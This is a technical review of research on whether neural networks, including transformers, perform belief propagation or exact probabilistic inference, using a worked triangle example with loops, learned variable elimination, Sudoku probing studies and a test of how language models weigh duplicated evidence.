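Two papers from 2026 use random grammars in which each hidden symbol can produce two or three children, so the tree varies but the exact answer can still be computed. In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) study root classification. They propose that networks learn the rules one level at a time, from correlations between the root and short strings of neighbouring symbols. From this they predict how the amount of training data needed grows with the number of rules and symbols, and results for both convolutional networks and transformers matched the prediction.

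They also argue that a learner which doesn't reconstruct the tree would need far more data than these networks did. This evidence for parsing doesn't rely on probes. But Parley and colleagues point out that when each sentence fits only one root, a network can succeed by tracking which symbols are *possible* for each stretch, without their probabilities. Success on such sentences is therefore evidence that the networks parse, but not that they use the inside-outside algorithm.

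In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) then had the networks predict the last symbol of a sentence. The grammar has three levels with eight symbols each, and its sentences are 8 to 27 symbols long, with 1,872 possible tree shapes. Parley tested the networks on the shape in which every symbol has three children. This shape has a probability of $2^{-13}$, or about one in 8,000, in the mixed training data, so the networks had to apply the rules to a tree shape they had almost never seen.

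The loss fell in stages, with plateaus at values that Parley could calculate from the grammar. At each successive plateau, the transformer used one more level of hidden symbols, much as the fixed-tree networks passed from BP$_4$ to BP$_0$. Early in training, only the first few layers did anything useful, and they relied on the last two or three symbols.

In the fully trained networks, probes found the most abstract hidden symbols in the middle layers, and the second half of the network gradually refined the prediction. One would expect this pattern from an inside pass up the tree followed by an outside pass down it. In the fixed-tree networks, by contrast, the highest ancestors became readable only in the last layer. When the shape of the tree is uncertain, the outside pass has to discard phrases that looked possible locally but don't fit the rest of the sentence, a step that isn't needed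 on a fixed tree with one missing symbol.

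## What happens when the variables form loops?

Belief propagation computes the exact marginals on a tree, so a correct answer there doesn't show whether a network used it or some other exact method. When the variables form a loop, belief propagation usually gives the wrong marginals, so an estimate read from a network can match either those or the exact ones.

### A triangle with two answers

Take three yes/no variables, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, each joined to the other two. Each pair contributes a weight of 4 when its values are equal and 1 when they differ. Evidence about $X_1$ favours yes by 3 to 1.

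The exact marginal of $X_1$ follows from symmetry. Without the evidence, swapping yes and no everywhere leaves every weight the same, so $X_1$ is equally likely to be yes or no. The evidence multiplies its odds by 3, which gives a probability of 0.750.

For belief propagation, we can write each message as odds, the number for yes divided by the number for no. If a sender's own evidence and the message from the third variable multiply to *r*, the sender passes on

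$$g(r) = \frac{4r+1}{r+4}.$$

All messages start at 1. In round 1, $X_1$ sends both neighbours $g(3) = 1.857$. In round 2, $X_2$ and $X_3$ send each other $g(1.857) = 1.439$. In round 3, each sends $X_1$ a message of 1.242, and the odds on $X_1$ become 3 × 1.242 × 1.242 = 4.63, or a probability of 0.822. Both messages contain only the evidence that $X_1$ sent out in round 1, but the algorithm multiplies them into the odds as if they were new evidence and sends that evidence round the loop again.

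| After round | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| 3 | 0.822 | 0.728 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.748 |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.758 |
| 9 | 0.833 | 0.763 |
| Limit | 0.834 | 0.763 |
| Exact | 0.750 | 0.697 |

A variable still leaves out of each message whatever it received from the recipient, but here the evidence comes back through the other neighbour. After round 3, the estimate for $X_1$ is the exact answer for a different graph: a chain of seven variables with $X_1$ in the middle and a copy of $X_1$ at each end, each copy with its own 3-to-1 evidence. Yang, Wang and Lan (2026) write in *Extended Neighborhood Message Passing for Inference in Loopy Factor Graphs* that belief propagation often "fails to distinguish new information from recirculated beliefs". They handle nearby loops as a unit, which gives exact marginals once the units are large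 enough to capture all the correlations the loops create. In the triangle, this means handling all three variables together.

Mean-field inference goes further wrong and settles at 0.969 for $X_1$. A readout of this one variable could therefore distinguish three methods.

Reversing the links, so that each pair has weight 1 when equal and 4 when different, makes the test stronger. The exact marginal of $X_1$ is still 0.750, but the evidence changes sign at every link and comes back as evidence against yes, so belief propagation settles at 0.674. A network that outputs 0.75 for both triangles can't be running belief propagation to convergence on them. It could still be running one or two rounds, since the estimate for $X_1$ is correct until round 3. Checking the estimate for $X_2$ in the original triangle would detect this, because it is 0.728 after two rounds and the exact value is 0.697.

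Even the broad theorem that every transformer performs belief propagation does not imply that transformers handle loops better than the algorithm does. According to *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, one pass is still one round of belief propagation on a graph with loops, and the network inherits the algorithm's limitations. The same paper compares belief propagation with brute-force calculation on 500 random graphs with one or two loops, including triangles, and reports almost no difference. This comparison tested only the algorithm, not a trained transformer.

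The random graphs also had mostly weak links. In our triangle, the product of a link's two "equal" weights is 16 times the product of its two "different" weights. That comparison drew the four weights at random between 0.1 and 1, which usually gives a ratio between about one third and three. An experimenter who tested a transformer on triangles with links this weak would have trouble telling which answer it matched.

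### A network trained to eliminate variables

*Variable elimination* is an exact method that avoids double counting by removing one variable at a time. Removing $X_3$ from the original triangle leaves a new weight between $X_1$ and $X_2$, which is 4 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 17 if they are equal and 4 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 8 if they differ. Multiplying by the weight already on that link gives 68 and 8. Removing $X_2$ then gives 68 + 8 = 76 for either value of $X_1$, so the 3-to-1 evidence alone determines the answer, 0.750.

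This takes a lot of computation because removing a variable requires a table over all its neighbours, and each yes/no neighbour doubles the table's size. Cheng and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with about 12 million parameters to imitate the procedure with compressed tables. At each step the model removes the variable with the fewest neighbours, predicts the resulting table as a product of small matrices, and updates the graph. Because the training examples were graphs labelled with their marginals, the experiment can show what a transformer learns when trained to do inference, but not what a transformer trained on text does without that training.

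The next table gives average errors on a standard set of inference problems. The error for a variable is the sum of the absolute errors in the probabilities of its values, so for a yes/no variable it is twice the error in the probability of "yes". The middle column gives the errors for a neural network that learns its own version of the message-passing updates.

| Graphs | Loopy belief propagation | Learned message passing | Learned elimination |
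|---|---|---|---|
| Grids | 0.074 | 0.040 | 0.019 |
| Bayesian networks | 0.051 | 0.031 | 0.015 |
| Medical diagnosis | 0.044 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| Random graphs | 0.139 | 0.069 | 0.033 |

On the random graphs, the worst error on a single variable was 0.512 with loopy belief propagation and 0.115 with learned elimination, so the model clearly did not just learn to reproduce belief propagation's mistakes. However, the reference values were exact only for the small graphs with treewidth up to 15 and were estimated by sampling for the others.

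#### Doubtful references on spin glasses

The most striking claims concern *spin glasses*, physics models in which each linked pair of yes/no variables is randomly set to favor matching or opposite values. Usually no arrangement satisfies every pair. On the harder spin glasses, loopy belief propagation never settled, while Cheng and colleagues report that their model's average error was only 0.048 with 500 fully connected variables.

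The researchers say they used junction trees to compute the reference values for fully connected graphs of up to 100 variables, but the largest table would then have $2^{100}$ entries, which no computer can store.

The second problem is symmetry. If nothing favours yes or no for any single variable, every exact marginal is 0.5, as in the triangle without its evidence. This is true of a third of the fully connected spin glasses and apparently of all the lattice ones, since the paper describes no such evidence for them. Yet Cheng and colleagues criticise a variant of belief propagation for giving nearly uniform marginals on a three-dimensional lattice, with a worst error of 0.995. A nearly uniform estimate can be that far off only if the reference value is close to 0 or 1. Unless the lattices had evidence that the paper doesn't mention, the uniform answer was right and the reference was wrong,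 perhaps because the sampler got stuck among arrangements on one side of the symmetry.

The calibration results are more convincing on the standard problems. Calibration error measures the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the statements it gives a probability of 0.8 are true. The average gap was 0.021 for learned elimination and 0.124 for loopy belief propagation. Calibration is a weaker test than matching the exact marginals, because a model that always output the overall frequency of yes would also be well calibrated.

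Researchers don't expect a fast method to find the right answer for some problems with many loops. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (2025) studies models that fill in masked symbols when many random constraints link the symbols. It runs belief propagation from both the true solution and random starting values, then compares the results to predict when filling in the symbols becomes computationally intractable. If a transformer missed the exact marginals on such a problem, we would learn little about its algorithm.

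### What can a Sudoku network tell us?

Sudoku has many loops, since each cell shares a row, column or 3 × 3 box with 20 others. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. It completely solved 97.5% of the puzzles in a held-out set. They then trained linear probes on the residual stream just after the last clue:

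| What the probes predict | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| The digit that fills a cell | about 0.8 |
| Which digits are still candidates for a cell | 1.0, in layers 4 to 6 |
| Which digits a row, column or box already contains | 1.0, from the middle layers on |

So the only fact about single cells that the probes struggled with was which digit fills a cell. A digit is a candidate for an empty cell if it is missing from the cell's row, column and box, so a linear probe can work out the candidates from the facts in the last row, but it can't work out which digit fills the cell that way. The candidate probes for two cells also pointed in similar directions if the cells shared a row, column or box, and even more so if they shared two. This fits a network that stores facts about rows, columns and boxes and has no separate list for each cell.

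The network also uses these facts. When Kniazev and Fijalkow edited the vectors to indicate that a digit was already in a cell's row, column and box, the edit changed the network's top prediction in 99% of cases at most layers.

But these facts involve no uncertainty. The clues settle whether row 2 contains a 7, so the posterior is 0 or 1. A network could also pass such exclusions around a loop forever without introducing errors, because ruling out a digit twice has the same effect as ruling it out once. Counting 3-to-1 evidence twice, however, turns it into 9-to-1 evidence. Perfect probe results on Sudoku therefore don't indicate what the network would do with the triangle.

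The network's output probabilities aren't marginals either, because they cover which cell the solution fills in next as well as the digit. When two cells each had only one possible digit, the network gave each of the two moves a probability of roughly one half, although both digits were certain. To get an estimate for one cell, we would have to divide the probability of each move in that cell by the total for its nine possible moves.

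This also helps explain a set of 91 neurons in the last layer. Each responds when one particular cell has a single candidate left, and raises the scores of all nine digits in that cell by about the same amount. The increase cancels when we divide by the cell's total, so these neurons affect when the network fills the cell but hardly affect which digit it chooses. In 98.8% of such cases, the right digit ranked first among the nine before the neurons acted.

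### Probable or only possible?

Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, trained a network that outputs a confidence for every digit in every cell. The network runs the same four layers 16 times, producing 729 new confidences each time. After the last iteration, the solver deletes candidates whose confidence is below about 0.1, guesses a digit if it can't yet finish, and runs the network again. Using a network with 800,000 parameters, the solver completed 99.988% of a set of very hard puzzles and gave four wrong answers in 1.27 million attempts.

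The training target for these confidences is whether a candidate is still possible, not its marginal probability. The target is 1 if at least one known solution that fits the current state uses the candidate, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a maze has ten shortest paths and a certain cell lies on three of them. If every path is equally likely, the marginal probability that the cell is on the path is 0.3. But "on" and "off" are both possible, so if training includes all ten paths, the target for each is 1 and the ideal confidences would add up to 2.

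In Sudoku, the solution is unique, so a digit is possible only if it is the answer. The target and the exact marginal are then the same, and a confidence between 0 and 1 reflects only the network's failure to work out the answer. It still isn't an ordinary probability, because the training penalty for wrongly deleting a candidate is eight times as large as for wrongly keeping one. If the best the network can do is give a digit a probability *p* of being right, the confidence that minimises the loss is

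$$s = \frac{8p}{1+7p}.$$

A digit with a probability of 0.3 would get a confidence of 0.77. With the threshold at 0.1, an ideally trained network would keep any candidate with more than a 1.4% chance of being right. An experimenter could reverse the formula to recover *p*. The network's separate digit scores, which are trained with ordinary cross-entropy and used for guessing, would be a more natural readout.

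Davis and colleagues trained all 16 iterations on the same final target, so nothing in training favours a particular intermediate value at, say, iteration 5. This makes the iterations less than ideal for a comparison with 16 rounds of belief propagation. The iterations do matter, since accuracy fell from 99.9% to 48% when the network had only one, but many iterative methods would also lose accuracy with a single iteration.

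### Has anyone tried the triangle?

No published study appears to have given the triangle, or a similar loop with known marginals, to a transformer that wasn't trained to do inference. The closest is *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026), which tested whether commercial language models count the same evidence more than once.

In the task, two sources each give three reports about a hidden yes/no state, and each report is right 65% of the time. The prompt states all the probabilities and how strongly the reports from one source depend on each other, from 0 (independent) to 1 (copies). Suppose yes and no are equally likely beforehand and all three reports from one source are yes. If we ignore the other source, the exact probability of yes is 0.865 when the reports are independent and 0.65 when they are copies.

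The researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to a source whose three reports agreed. A weight of 1 means the model treated the reports as one independent report, and 3 means it treated them as three.

| Dependence | Exact | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 1.700 | 1.702 | 2.640 | 0.672 |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 1.274 | 1.275 | 2.177 | 0.782 |

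Opus and Sol were almost exactly right. Haiku overcounted, even giving three copies a weight of 2.9. Luna gave the reports too little weight and stayed closer to the prior.

Telling the models to count each source only once didn't always help. With independent reports, Opus and Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their average squared error rose by 0.044 because they threw away good evidence. Haiku's answers got worse with independent reports and better with copied reports.

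Shao and colleagues ran Opus and Sol with built-in reasoning on and Haiku and Luna with it off, but they let all four write text before answering. Any of the models could therefore have worked through the formula in text, so we can't tell from the results what their layers compute in a single pass. The variables also form a tree, with the hidden state at the top, the sources below it and the reports at the bottom. Belief propagation is exact on this tree and discounts the copies correctly, so Opus's answers fit both belief propagation and exact inference. Since a tree has no loops, Haiku's double counting must have another cause.
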